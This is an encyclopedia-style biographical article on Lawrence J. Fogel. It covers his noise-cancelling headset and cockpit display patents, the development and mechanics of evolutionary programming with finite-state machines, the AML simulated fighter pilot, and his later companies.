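# Lawrence J. Fogel: engineer and founder of evolutionary programming

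## What did Fogel do as an electrical and human-factors engineer?

Lawrence J. Fogel (1928–2007) was an American engineer who spent the first dozen years of his career working on radios and cockpits. Computer scientists remember him for evolutionary programming, which he began developing in 1960. In this method, a computer makes random changes, or mutations, to candidate problem-solvers and keeps the ones that score best. It was an early branch of evolutionary computation, the family of methods that search for solutions by repeated random variation and selection. In *In Memoriam*, a 2008 obituary in a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), Vincenzo Piuri also credits him with some of the earliest patents in active noise cancellation, the technique used in noise-cancelling headphones. Other biographical accounts wrongly call him the technique's inventor.

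The fullest dated outline of Fogel's career is in *Biography of Dr. Larry Fogel* (1995), which his son Gary Fogel wrote for a model-aircraft society and updated in 2007.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, New York University |
| 1948–1949 | Watson Laboratories, US Air Force |
| 1950–1953 | Coles Signal Laboratory, US Army Signal Corps |
| 1952 | Master's degree in electrical engineering, Rutgers University |
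| 1953 or 1954 to 1956 | Stavid Engineering |
| 1956–1960 | Convair, a division of General Dynamics, San Diego |
| 1960–1961 | National Science Foundation, on leave from Convair |
| 1961–1965 | General Dynamics/Astronautics, San Diego |
| 1964 | Doctorate, University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) |
| 1965–1982 | Decision Science, Inc., his first company |
| 1982–1993 | Titan Systems, then ORINCON |
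| 1993–2007 | Natural Selection, Inc., which he co-founded |

Gary Fogel dates the start at Stavid to 1954. Other accounts have 1953, and the record does not settle it.

Much of Fogel's early work involved getting a signal through noise. At Watson, he computed antenna patterns for radio direction finders and designed filters that improved the signal-to-noise ratio of an Air Force radio set. At Coles, he ran a new group that installed communication and navigation equipment in Army aircraft, including helicopters. At Stavid, he directed field operation of the guidance system for the Regulus missile aboard submarines and designed altimeters, airspeed indicators and other flight instruments. Designing these instruments took him into human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when operating machines, which engineers use to improve the machines' design.

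### A headset that subtracts noise

When two sound waves reach the eardrum together, their pressures add, and the eardrum responds to the sum at each instant. A wave and its exact mirror image therefore cancel completely, as Acoustics Today (2024) illustrates with two sinusoidal signals of equal amplitude and opposite phase. To use this effect against noise, an engineer has to generate the mirror image fast enough to cancel it.

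Piuri traces Fogel's interest in noise cancellation to helicopters, whose main rotor interfered with speech over the radio. Fogel thought to pick up the rotor's noise with a separate microphone, invert that signal and add it back. His patent, *Apparatus for improving intelligence under high ambient noise levels* (1960), concerns aircraft in general, whose engines could push cabin noise past the threshold of pain. ("Intelligence" is a radio engineer's term for the content of a message.) Piuri's story is plausible, since Fogel's Army job covered helicopters.

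Fogel first considered using loudspeakers to quiet a whole space. He rejected the idea because the phase and level of the noise vary from point to point and the loudspeaker's output could make the system oscillate. A headset largely avoids these problems. A second microphone, preferably one that picks up sound from all directions, samples the noise close to the listener's head. A circuit inverts this signal, and an amplifier combines it with the incoming radio voice and drives the earphones.

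Suppose, for example, that the earphone lets through a quarter of the outside noise, and the second microphone registers a noise pressure of +20 and, a moment later, −16. Pressures of +5 and then −4 reach the ear. The circuit divides the microphone's signal by four and flips its sign.

| Pressure at the eardrum | First instant | A moment later |
|---|---|---|
| Voice from the radio | +2 | −1 |
| Noise leaking through the earphone | +5 | −4 |
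| Inverted noise from the second microphone | −5 | +4 |
| Sum | +2 | −1 |

Adding an inverted copy of the noise cancels it and leaves only the voice. The circuit does not have to be designed for a particular kind of noise, but it needs a good copy delivered at the right moment, and the timing is the hard part. If the inverted copy arrives late by a time τ, a tone of frequency *f* leaves a residue of 2 sin(π*f*τ) times the original noise. With a delay of a tenth of a millisecond, in which sound travels about 3.4 centimetres, the residue at 200 cycles per second is about 13 percent of the original. At 2,000 cycles per second it is 118 percent, so the added signal makes the noise louder.

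Fogel's circuit includes a phase control, to correct for differences in path length and in the speed of sound through the various parts, and a tone control that concentrates the cancellation at low frequencies. The earphone padding already blocks high-pitched noise fairly well, so the two methods complement each other. The circuit has no microphone at the ear to check the result, so someone has to set the controls correctly. The patent includes no measurements of how well the arrangement worked.

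Two of Fogel's other communication patents do not cancel noise, though biographers sometimes describe them that way. *Method of improving intelligence under random noise interference*, filed on the same day in April 1954 and issued in 1958, describes a circuit that removes pieces of the speech itself. Vowels carry most of the energy in speech, while consonants do more to make words recognisable. According to the research Fogel cites, frequencies below 1,000 cycles per second hold 80 percent of the power of speech but contribute only 10 percent to its articulation. If a listener in a noisy cabin turns up the volume, the vowels saturate the ear, which then misses the consonants in between. Fogel's circuit detects the loud vowel peaks and shuts a gate very briefly during each, relying on the listener's mind to fill the gap. He also suggested sending a second channel of information through the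 gaps.

The other is Fogel's *System for improving intelligibility* (1960), an early form of spatial audio for a pilot who must monitor several radios at once. It sends each radio's signal to one ear slightly before the other, so that each voice seems to come from its own direction. In a second version, a motor varies the delay continuously so that the voice seems to move, because Fogel thought a listener could follow a moving source more easily than a fixed one. Both patents, like the noise-cancelling one, cite a section of the patent law that then covered inventions by government employees. This suggests the ideas grew out of his work for the Army, although he filed all three patents after he left.

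### Who had the idea first?

Paul Lueg had described the principle two decades earlier. In his *Process of silencing sound oscillations* (1936), first filed in Germany in January 1933, a microphone picks up a sound, an amplifier passes it on, and a loudspeaker reproduces it in opposite phase. For a single tone in a pipe, Lueg produced the opposite phase by adjusting the distance between the microphone and the loudspeaker. For irregular noise in the open, he placed both at the same distance from the source and reversed the loudspeaker's poles, the same inversion Fogel used. The reference list in Fogel's patent includes Lueg's patent.

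Lueg's claim to the first description of active noise control is disputed. Mangiante (2008) credits the engineer Henri Coanda, who filed French patents in 1930 and 1932. De Heering (1993), in *Comments on "On the invention of active noise control by Paul Lueg"*, puts Coanda ahead by only a few weeks, which fits the 1932 filing. Either date is too early for Fogel to have been first. But Lueg did not get his idea to work, which Hansen, Snyder and colleagues attribute partly to the amplifiers of the day and partly to an oversimplified design, so there was still something to invent in the 1950s.

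Engineers at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) applied to patent a noise-reducing headset on 30 November 1953, four months before Fogel. This weakens the better case for him, that he was first to put the principle into a headset. Hawley and Simshauser (1961), in *Noise reduction system*, placed a microphone outside the earcap, passed its signal through a network that corrected phase and strength, and fed the result to the earphone along with the voice. Their patent issued on 14 February 1961, seven weeks after Fogel's, which may be why he is reputed to hold the first one. Hawley (1994), in *The invention of the negative hearing aid*, recalled that the work grew out of a 1947 Air Force contract and that a demonstration system cut the noise under the earcap by 10 decibels, to roughly a third of its original pressure. He was remembering his own work forty years later, but he does report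 a working device and a measurement. He also credits an RCA colleague, Harry Olson, with a loudspeaker system for noisy workplaces. When Wheeler, Rawlinson and colleagues later built noise reduction into aircrew helmets, with the microphone inside the ear defender, they traced the concept to a 1953 study by Olson and May, not to Fogel.

The new part of Fogel's patent seems to be that it sends the inverted noise to the transmitting amplifier as well as to the earphones, so that the person at the far end also hears a cleaner voice. Both of the patent's claims require this double connection. Fogel also described a lighter set with a single microphone, which samples noise while the user listens and carries the voice when the user presses the transmit key. These are sensible refinements by someone who had installed radios in aircraft. Nobody has documented a service headset built to the design,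 and Google Patents lists only three later patents that cite it. Piuri refers to "some of the earliest patents", but "one of the earliest patents" would be about right.

### The pilot inside the loop

By 1956, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel*, Fogel had formulated a mathematical model of the human operator as one component of an aircraft's flight control system. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, treats the pilot and aircraft as a loop. The pilot reads an instrument, compares the reading with the attitude he wants and moves the stick. The aircraft responds, and the instrument changes. With equations for the pilot as well as the autopilot and airframe, an engineer could calculate whether the whole loop will settle down or oscillate. Fogel published "The Human Computer in Flight Control" on the subject in 1957.

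His model included anticipation, which pilots need because they take time to react. In an example that is not Fogel's own, a fighter rolling at 60 degrees per second turns through 18 degrees in the 0.3 seconds a pilot might take to react. A pilot who corrected only the error he had just seen would always be correcting an old one, and would overshoot. Practised pilots allow for the delay by using the rate of change as well as the reading. The simplest prediction is the present bank angle plus the roll rate multiplied by the time ahead.

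The anticipatory display followed directly from the pilot's need to compute the future. The instrument panel can do that computation and show the answer, which lets the pilot "fly ahead" of the aircraft. In *New Instrumentation Concepts for Manned Flight* (1959), Fogel argued that fast aircraft already leave too little time for decisions, and that displaying some future state of the vehicle would overcome the lag of both pilot and machine. The programme at Convair went from theory to experiments on analog computers.

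In the same paper, Fogel proposed Kinalog ("kinesthetic analog") as a remedy for vertigo. The inner ear senses changes in rotation but stops sensing a steady one. In a well-flown turn, gravity and acceleration together press the pilot straight down into the seat, and after a while a banked pilot feels upright. Meanwhile, the conventional artificial horizon keeps a small aircraft symbol fixed and tilts the line behind it, as if seen through a porthole. In *What Moves, the Airplane or the World?*, Johnson and Roscoe (1970) reviewed a 1947 collection of 270 errors pilots made with instruments. In 19 of them the pilot read the bank angle backwards, and 14 came from a conflict between what the pilot felt and what the attitude display showed.

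Fogel therefore designed the picture to match what the pilot feels. As the aircraft rolls into a 45-degree bank, the pilot feels the roll and the aircraft symbol tilts against a level horizon. As the turn continues, the pilot's sense of "up" drifts towards the cockpit roof and the whole picture rotates with it, until the symbol is upright and the horizon slopes. The angle between the symbol and the horizon stays correct throughout. His patent on the cockpit, US 2,960,906, was issued in November 1960.

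Kinalog has to predict how quickly a given pilot's sensations drift, which is difficult. Van Droogenbroeck (2024), in *Enhancement of the PFD to Improve Bank Angle Representation*, notes that the threshold for sensing a roll varies between individuals and rises with fatigue. Her review supports Fogel's diagnosis of the problem, citing one line of experiments in which pilots made 11.2 times more reversal errors when the displayed bank was opposite to the one they expected. These results give little indication of whether Kinalog would solve the problem.

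Fogel's own tests could not settle the matter. He described them as a "cursory evaluation" by ground simulation and found the results promising. But Johnson and Roscoe warned that nobody had established the validity of ground simulators for questions where physical acceleration matters, and Kinalog depends entirely on acceleration. Kinalog also did not displace the standard instrument. Johnson and Roscoe found the conventional artificial horizon still in common use in 1970, and Van Droogenbroeck used a moving-horizon display as her baseline in 2024, listing Kinalog among earlier research. She also gives a practical reason not to change how the display moves: pilots would need retraining and might make new errors in the meantime.

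### Reliability and "biotechnology"

Besides working on cockpit design at Convair, Fogel headed the Reliability Group, which looked after the F-102 and F-106 interceptors, the Model 880 jet airliner and various missile and electronic products. His 1959 paper lists the same affiliation. Reliability engineers estimate how likely a system is to work when needed and look for the parts that make it less reliable. Even if each of a machine's 1,000 essential parts is 99.9 percent reliable and fails independently, the machine works only about 37 percent of the time. After his year in Washington, Fogel devised a reliability data system called COFEC for the Atlas, America's first intercontinental ballistic missile. Gary Fogel mentions the system but does not describe how it worked, so its importance is hard to judge.

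In 1960 Fogel joined the founding editorial board of the human-factors profession's electronics journal, and he and J. Lyman wrote the chapter "The Human Component" for a 1961 handbook of automation. His own book, *Biotechnology: Concepts and Applications*, appeared in 1963. Biotechnology then meant the engineering study of living and human systems, not genetic engineering. According to Gary Fogel, the book covered human factors, the modelling of sensing in living organisms, and bionics, which applies nature's solutions to machines. Piuri calls it the definitive treatment of bionics for its time, and Gary Fogel's judgment is similar, but Piuri was writing an obituary and Gary is Fogel's son, so both are likely to be generous. Fogel took his doctorate at UCLA in 1964, with biotechnology in this sense as his major subject.

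## How did he arrive at evolutionary programming, and how did it work?

In July 1960 Fogel took a year's leave from Convair to work in Washington as special assistant to Richard Bolt, associate director of research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. The American Society for Cybernetics describes his job as reviewing and projecting the nation's needs as science advanced. His elder son David says in a podcast interview, Flyover Labs' *E71* (2016), that the task was to prepare a report for Congress on what research to fund.

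That report was the National Science Foundation's *Investing in scientific progress, 1961-1970* (1961). The Foundation issued it under its own name, so it is unclear how much of it Fogel wrote. It projected that the output of scientists and engineers would double by 1970. The Foundation concluded that the country would need them all and could train them without leaving other professions short of talent, since science would take only about 4 percent of the most able people. The obstacle was funding. In *The Director's Statement*, which summarises the study, the Foundation's director estimated that academic science already needed another $1.5 billion for equipment and facilities, and that a decade of growth would take about $10 billion more.

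According to David, artificial intelligence was among the many fields his father looked at that year. Researchers were mostly trying either to model the brain or to write down the rules by which people solve problems, an approach then known as heuristic programming. Fogel disliked both. In the San Diego Reader's 2002 family profile, *La Jollan David Fogel invented Blondie*, Lawrence recalls thinking that people knew too little about the brain to copy it, and that hand-written rules only solved problems people had already solved. He thought real intelligence meant solving new problems in new ways. Evolution had produced new solutions for billions of years, and human beings were only one of them, so he proposed to simulate evolution instead of people.

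By the same account, he took the idea to his director of research at the NSF, who told him he would never be able to search such an "immense space" of possibilities. The director may have been Bolt, whose title fits, but Fogel does not name him. According to the profile, Fogel habitually told stories as dialogue and played all the parts, so the wording is probably his own. The profile also says he left this boss for Convair in 1962, which is too late. His leave ended in July 1961, the American Society for Cybernetics places him back at General Dynamics that year, and by February 1962 he had published an early paper on the idea, "Autonomous Automata", in a magazine. If the conversation took place while he was at the NSF, it was in 1960 or 1961.

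Two colleagues at Convair then joined him. Fogel remembered one as a pure mathematician who thought they should be able to prove the method worked, and the other as a director of computer research who suggested simulations after seeing how poorly Fogel programmed. Fogel does not name them, but they are almost certainly Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, his co-authors on the main papers of 1964 to 1966, who later left with him to found Decision Science. It is not clear which of them was the mathematician.

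### Evolving a predictor

Fogel's candidates were finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed set of internal states, each with a table of rules. When an input symbol arrives, the rule for the current state gives an output symbol and the next state. The states act as a memory, because the same input can produce different outputs depending on what came before. In *Inanimate Intellect Through Evolution*, a 1967 article for Naval Research Reviews, Fogel describes a man as a machine with three states: asleep, awake and panicking. A sleeping man ignores most inputs, but some wake him. Once awake, he may panic, and a panicking man may faint and return to sleep.

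Fogel reduced the machine's environment to a string of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and its task to predicting the next one. The procedure, as David sets it out in David Fogel's *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (1994), runs as follows:

1. The program creates a population of machines at random.
2. It runs each machine through all the symbols observed so far and compares each output with the symbol that came next.
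3. A payoff function scores each prediction, and the machine's own score is, for example, the average.
4. Each machine produces offspring by random mutation. The program can change an output symbol, change a move between states, add a state, delete a state or change the starting state.
5. The program scores the offspring on the same history and keeps the best machines, old or new, as the next parents.
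6. After some rounds of steps 4 and 5, the best machine predicts a symbol that has not yet appeared. The real symbol then joins the history, and the program returns to step 2.

The early versions used small populations. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, describe a program that produces one offspring from a single parent and keeps whichever scores higher. They published their fullest account in a 1966 book, *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*. According to *Evolutionary Programming*, a set of lecture slides on the book, the program in its prediction experiments started with identical machines, produced one offspring from each of three parents, and kept the best three of the six.

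The payoff function set the method apart from conventional forecasting, which usually minimises the average squared error and so treats a near miss as nearly right. Fogel pointed out that if a missile has only one shot and misses, it doesn't matter how close it came. Users of his method could assign any value to each right or wrong prediction, and could change the values over time. They could also penalise each machine for its size, for example by 0.01 per state, so that the simpler of two equally good predictors scores higher. Without this penalty, a machine can grow until it is little more than a copy of the symbols it has received.

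In an invented example of one round, the observed series is 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, and each correct prediction earns one point. The parent machine has two states, A and B, and starts in A. It always predicts that the next symbol will be 1. In state A, it moves to B after reading 0 and stays in A after reading 1. In state B, it moves to A after reading either symbol. A mutation changes one prediction, so the offspring predicts 0 after reading 1 in state A.

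| State | Symbol read | Parent predicts | Offspring predicts | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Correct** | | **6 of 8** | **8 of 8** | |

The offspring replaces its parent. It reads the ninth symbol, a 1, in state A and therefore predicts 0 for the unseen tenth, which is right if the pattern continues.

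The parent always predicts 1, the most common symbol, so its second state seems to do nothing. But no one-state machine can score more than 6, because a 1 is sometimes followed by another 1 and sometimes by a 0, and telling the two cases apart takes memory. With a penalty of 0.01 per state, a one-state machine that always predicts 1 would score 0.74 and the two-state parent only 0.73. The penalty could therefore have eliminated the second state, which the winning mutation needed.

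### What the machines could predict

Fogel's superior was right about the size of the space. With two symbols, there are *n* × (2*n*)^(2*n*) ways to fill in the table of an *n*-state machine and choose its starting state. For eight states, that is about 1.5 × 10^20. Fogel was betting that selection could produce a good machine after testing only a tiny fraction of them.

The first experiments used a repeating pattern of twelve symbols, 101110011101. Starting from a five-state machine, the machines grew to between eight and ten states, and in the best of four experiments perfect predictors appeared after the nineteenth symbol. Fogel and his son later tried the same pattern again, and one run produced a perfect eight-state predictor by the 63rd prediction after testing only 12,603 offspring (Fogel and Fogel, 1986, *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*). This is good evidence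 for Fogel's bet, though the pattern is simple and many machines fit it.

The result also depended on how likely each kind of mutation was. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel recall in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* that the original experiments made each kind equally likely. In 1986 the Fogels raised the chance of adding a state to 30 percent and cut the chance of deleting one to 10 percent. Five of ten runs then produced perfect predictors, compared with none of thirty earlier runs.

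A harder test in the 1966 book was to predict the prime numbers. The string has a 1 in every position whose number is prime and a 0 everywhere else, so it begins 01101010001. *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, a longer version of the lecture slides that shares the book's title, describes a design with five machines, ten rounds of mutation and selection before each prediction, and a penalty of 0.01 per state. The machines eventually predicted quite well with very few states. This is easy because primes become less common as numbers get larger. A machine that always answers 0 is right for 75 of the first 100 numbers and 832 of the first 1,000.

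Fogel and his colleagues therefore changed the payoff. A correctly predicted 1 now earned as many points as there were 0s before it, and a correct 0 as many as there were 1s before it. They also let the machines use a longer stretch of history. The machines then came to treat multiples of 2 and 3 as non-prime, with hints of the same for multiples of 5. A loop of six states can track divisibility by 2 and 3, but including 5 takes a loop of thirty, which may be why progress stopped there. No finite-state machine could have predicted the primes perfectly. A perfect predictor's outputs would match its next inputs, so it could run on its own outputs, but a machine with a limited number of states that does this must eventually settle into a repeating cycle, and the sequence of primes never does.

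The 1967 article gives exact scores for other experiments. In one, Fogel took a repeating signal with eight possible symbols, numbered 0 to 7, and added noise by moving randomly chosen symbols up or down by one. The program saw 40 symbols before making its first prediction, and Fogel scored its first 81 predictions.

| Symbols the noise left alone | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
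| 82.5% | 59.3% |
| 69.6% | 39.5% |
| 60.4% | 23.5% |
| 56.2% | 22.2% |
| 0% | 70.4% |

In the middle rows, someone who already knew the signal could expect to be right about as often as the noise left a symbol unchanged, so even light noise greatly reduced the program's accuracy. The last row is odd because the program got 57 of 81 right, or 70 percent. If every symbol moves up or down with equal chance, nobody can guess the direction more than half the time on average. Fogel's explanation is that the evolved machine's cycle closely followed the edges of the noisy signal, but that would account for only 50 percent. A score that high would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tries, so the noise or the scoring probably differed from his description.

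Another result is more convincing. Fogel listed the powers of 2 and 3 in order of size and replaced each with its remainder after division by 7. The program predicted 56.6 percent of the first 216 remainders correctly, and 78 percent of the last 50. Fogel compared this with the 8.5 percent achieved by always predicting the most frequent symbol so far. That is a weak comparison, because the remainder is never 0 and a random guess among the other six values would be right about 17 percent of the time, though the program still did more than three times as well as that.

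The method failed at classification. The experimenters drew sixteen signals in four groups, with similar peaks and valleys within each group, and evolved a predictor for each signal. They expected each predictor to do better on the other signals in its group than on signals outside it. Each did well on its own signal, but the groups could not be identified from its scores on the others. Fogel replied that a program's measure of similarity need not match people's, and that requiring it to match had held artificial intelligence back. He may have been right about the field, but the experimenters had themselves chosen the grouping as the result the method should produce.

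Fogel also returned to the problem of modelling the pilot. He evolved finite-state machines to reproduce a human operator's responses in flight control, coded in 64 symbols, and found the human harder to match than an artificial stand-in because the human's behaviour varied. Such a model can also help control the system it imitates, because the program can use it to find which input should produce the desired output. When Fogel tried this on an unknown five-state device, 20 of the first 50 control decisions (40 percent) were correct, whereas feeding the desired symbols straight into the device would have worked 20 percent of the time. The Navy, the Air Force and NASA supported the research. While still at Convair, Fogel, Owens and Walsh applied the method to a forecasting problem for NASA in *Adaption of Evolutionary Programming to the Prediction of Solar Flares* (1966).

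### The dissertation and the book

Fogel completed his 1964 dissertation while this work was under way. Later writers on evolutionary computation usually cite it as *On the Organization of Intellect*. The American Society for Cybernetics calls it *On the Origin of Intellect*, probably a mistake influenced by Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

The 1966 book goes from theory to prediction, classification and control, and then to ideas that Fogel and his co-authors had not had time to test properly. They had used only mutation, but thought recombination, in which two parents both contribute to an offspring, was worth trying because it had succeeded in nature. They also suggested keeping some lower-ranked machines in case the environment changed suddenly. In one experiment they had made such a change by swapping all the symbols partway through, and the machines grew rapidly as the population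 lost its fit to the old pattern.

### Fogel's view of machine intelligence

The book defines intelligent behaviour as predicting one's environment and turning each prediction into a suitable response, given some goal. The 1967 article adds that intelligence can be measured by how well something succeeds at many different goals in many different environments. By either definition, a machine could be intelligent without resembling a brain or a person. Fogel also offered a stricter test, under which a machine is intelligent only if it solves problems that people have been unable to solve, and does so by discovering new techniques rather than by sheer speed. He said evolutionary programming "appears to offer such a capability", but none of the experiments in the article passes that test.

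He also saw evolution as a form of scientific method. A scientist proposes models, checks them against observations and keeps the ones that hold up. In the program, mutation produces the models and selection tests them. Fogel and his co-authors concluded in the book that simulating evolution mechanises the scientific method, and that induction, which had seemed to require imagination, could become a routine procedure. The comparison leaves out much of what scientists do, because Fogel gave the program its observations and payoff, whereas a scientist also has to decide what to observe and which questions matter. Fogel acknowledged that random mutation was only a rudimentary form of creativity, and that higher forms combine models that have already proved useful.

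Fogel expected machines to relieve people of routine decisions first, and to take on more responsibility as they improved. He also expected them to model themselves. A player's moves can change its later choices, so it benefits from modeling itself as well as its opponent. He considered the ability to manipulate such models a prerequisite for consciousness. He thought the program could never be completely self-aware, since "The cat can never taste its own tongue". But he thought programs might eventually give machines some self-awareness and the ability to generate their own goals.

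In the 1967 article, Fogel warned that the automation of intellect "can pose a significant threat to society". The direct danger was that people would lose the challenges that keep human intellect in shape. The indirect danger was that societies, which he regarded as machines made of communicating organisms, would preserve their structure even as their members' goals changed. He did not connect either danger to the machines with their own goals that he had predicted a paragraph earlier.

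## What did his companies do with the method?

Fogel, Owens and Walsh left General Dynamics, Convair's parent, in 1965 and founded Decision Science, Inc. in San Diego. It was the first company to focus on solving real problems with evolutionary computation, according to *Lawrence J. Fogel*, a biography on the engineering-history wiki ETHW.

Fogel and his son David tell the story of the break with Convair slightly differently. In the San Diego Reader profile, Fogel recalls that the three men had won a few contracts within about a year. Convair then told them that there was no money in research, that it wanted to build Atlas weapons systems, and that they should leave. David told Flyover Labs that his father had won a Navy contract and that the firm told him either to take it and start his own company or to get back to work. (The podcast transcript attributes this ultimatum to "Congress", evidently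 a mishearing of "Convair".) In both accounts, the firm did not want research that somebody else was already paying for. The accounts are probably not independent, because David was a small child in 1965 and presumably heard the story from his father.

According to Piuri, the new company's first computers ran at perhaps half the speed of an Apple II, a home computer of the late 1970s. Its early work included the evolved models of human operators that Fogel had described in 1967. In July 1968, NASA published Fogel and Moore's report on the subject, *Modeling human operator with finite-state machines*. The company's best-documented product is a simulated fighter pilot.

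### A computer that could dogfight

In 1968 NASA's Langley Research Center hired Decision Science to write a program to act as the opponent in a flight simulator that Langley was building. The simulator had two spheres, each 40 feet across, with a cockpit and projectors that showed the sky, the ground and the enemy aircraft. Two pilots could fight each other in it, but pilots are inconsistent, which makes it hard to tell whether a result is due to the aircraft or the person flying it, so NASA wanted an opponent that always flew by the same logic. The program had to work in real time and fly any aircraft.

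The company responded with the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML), which *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes in detail. George Burgin, the principal investigator, also wrote the second volume, on the code, with Fogel's co-founder (Burgin and Owens, 1975).

The team first thought of programming the classic manoeuvres that pilots learn, such as the "high-speed yo-yo". They gave this up because the textbook rules were too vague to program and the program would have needed changes for every new aircraft. Fighter pilots also told them that they rarely finish a classic manoeuvre in a real dogfight, because the situation changes too quickly. AML therefore builds its flight out of short pieces, each defined by a bank angle, a thrust setting and a load factor (lift divided by weight, which determines how hard the aircraft turns). Every half-second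 to two seconds, it chooses the next piece in four steps:

1. It fits a curve through three of the opponent's past positions, typically a second apart, and extends the curve two to four seconds ahead. If the opponent moved 600 feet north in one second and 500 feet in the next, for example, the program expects 400 feet and then 300.
2. It draws up a list of trial manoeuvres, normally at least four. An aircraft that is already turning can continue the turn, turn as hard as possible in a plane tilted slightly to one side or the other, or fly straight. The program adds further options in some situations, such as a hard turn towards the opponent's expected position.
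3. It predicts where each trial manoeuvre would take its own aircraft, treating the path as an arc of a circle.
4. It answers a set of yes-or-no questions about each predicted situation, adds up the weights of the "yes" answers, and flies the manoeuvre with the highest total.

The four basic questions are in the table below, with invented answers for three manoeuvres and a weight of 1 for each question.

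| Question | Continue the turn | Turn hard towards the opponent | Fly straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the opponent in front of me? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Am I behind the opponent? | No | Yes | No |
| Can I see the opponent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the opponent unable to see me? | No | No | No |
| **Score** | **2** | **3** | **1** |

The program would turn hard towards the opponent. Other questions covered whether either aircraft was in a position to fire, how quickly the two were closing, and how much energy each had in speed and height. The version NASA tested in December 1973 had 12 questions, and the later one had 15. The weights were usually all 1, but the later version also took 13 points off any manoeuvre likely to end less than 300 feet above the ground.

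### How well did it fly?

In the 1973 tests AML fought two experienced opponents.

| Date | Human opponent | Fights | AML won | Human won | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December | Navy pilot with about 150 combat missions in the F-4 fighter over Vietnam | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 19 December | NASA engineer who had probably fought more simulated F-4 dogfights there than anyone else | 14 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

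In the first series, both sides flew simulated F-4s, and the winner was the aircraft that spent longer behind its opponent while facing it. AML won one fight by holding the advantage for 0.08 seconds and another by a margin of 0.8 seconds. Over all 15 fights, however, AML held the advantage for a total of 270 seconds and the Navy pilot for 44.

AML also had an aircraft that was easier to fly. An F-4 was likely to spin if its pilot rolled quickly while turning hard at low speed. AML's aircraft could do this safely and stayed perfectly controllable at very low speeds. The Navy pilot spun in five of the 15 fights. AML won seven of the other ten, but its better handling would have helped it in those too. In the second series, the team left out some fights in which the human spun almost at once. Burgin and colleagues acknowledged the advantage and recommended that AML work the same control surfaces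 as the pilot. However, the 1973 version often pulled out of dives too early, which helped its opponents.

The tests therefore show that AML was a strong opponent, but not that its tactics were better than a good pilot's. One pilot said he would not have guessed from the way the aircraft flew that no human was at the controls.

### Was AML evolutionary programming?

Later accounts link AML to Fogel's method. According to ETHW, the evolutionary programming methods he developed "led to" it. Burgin went further in a reminiscence published alongside Piuri's obituary of Fogel, recalling that their work together centred on evolutionary programming and listing air combat and missile evasion among its applications.

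Burgin led the project, so his memory deserves weight, but the program he described in 1975 does not evolve anything. It lists manoeuvres by fixed rules, scores them, flies the best one and makes a new list a second or so later. It has no mutation and no population of candidates that produce offspring. Like evolutionary programming, AML scores many candidates and chooses the best, but so do many other methods, including most chess programs.

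In a version that flew both aircraft, users could have the program vary six quantities at random, including the estimated range and the time between decisions, in most cases by up to 20 percent either way. This imitated the misjudgements of human pilots. Unlike an evolutionary program, the program did not keep the variations that worked well.

Mutation and selection could have searched for better question weights and for new manoeuvres. Nobody had yet tried systematically to find the best weights. AML also sometimes lost because the best manoeuvre was not on its list, and Burgin and colleagues suggested finding these cases with the help of expert pilots and adding the missing manoeuvres by hand. Burgin may have been thinking of other air-combat work at the company, or using the term loosely. Either way, AML is not evidence that evolutionary programming could beat fighter pilots.

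AML later moved even further from evolution. In *Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation*, Burgin and Sidor (1988) describe about 15 years of versions, including one for a single aircraft fighting two opponents and others for evading missiles. A newer version chose its manoeuvres using IF-THEN rules, much like the hand-written rules Fogel had rejected in 1960. Burgin and Sidor had the old and new versions fight each other to find weaknesses in both, and hoped the new one would eventually fly a real aircraft.

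### From Titan to Natural Selection

Titan Systems, a defence contractor, acquired Decision Science in 1982 and made it a division. Fogel told the San Diego Reader that most of his projects at Titan had nothing to do with simulated evolution, but his 1986 experiments with David on predicting symbols, which were Titan work for the Army, did involve it. David had started there one day a week while finishing his bachelor's degree, and became full-time after he graduated. Father and son then worked together at another company, ORINCON, from 1988 to 1993.

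In 1993, when Fogel was about 65, he founded Natural Selection, Inc. with his wife Eva and David. At first he and David were the only employees. By 2002 there were 13, and Eva managed payroll and human resources.

People other than Fogel did most of the work on Natural Selection, Inc.'s best-known projects. The company's *Timeline* begins with two projects from 1995: software to help Agouron Pharmaceuticals discover drugs, and a system for California's transport department that controlled the flow of cars onto freeways. David worked on detecting breast cancer in mammograms, and he and Kumar Chellapilla evolved a program that played checkers at expert level. Fogel's younger son, Gary, a biologist, joined in 1998 and worked on biological problems, including the search for HIV drugs. The company also worked on DNA sequencing for Beckman Coulter and on RNA structures for Isis Pharmaceuticals.

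Lawrence Fogel's own speciality was military planning, and he did use evolution there. *Evolving Command, Control, Communications, Computers, and Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) Decisions* (Porto and Fogel, 2002) describes how the company combined evolutionary programming with ModSAF, a military combat simulator. The program paused the simulated battle, recorded the position of each side and predicted what the enemy would do next. It then evolved a set of plans, gave the best one to the simulated vehicles and resumed the battle. It repeated this process as the situation changed.

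A later version used another simulator, JANUS, and spread the work over several computers so the battle did not have to stop. Users could make an opponent more or less intelligent by changing how many alternative plans the program considered. For the Air Force, Porto and Fogel built a small prototype that planned flights past surface-to-air missile sites. In one test they added a no-fly zone and let the plans evolve for 206 generations.

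Porto and Fogel repeatedly call such plans "optimal", but a program that tests a small sample of the possible plans cannot guarantee that it has found the best one. A better argument for the method is that planners need a good plan in time to use it, and checking every possibility would take too long.

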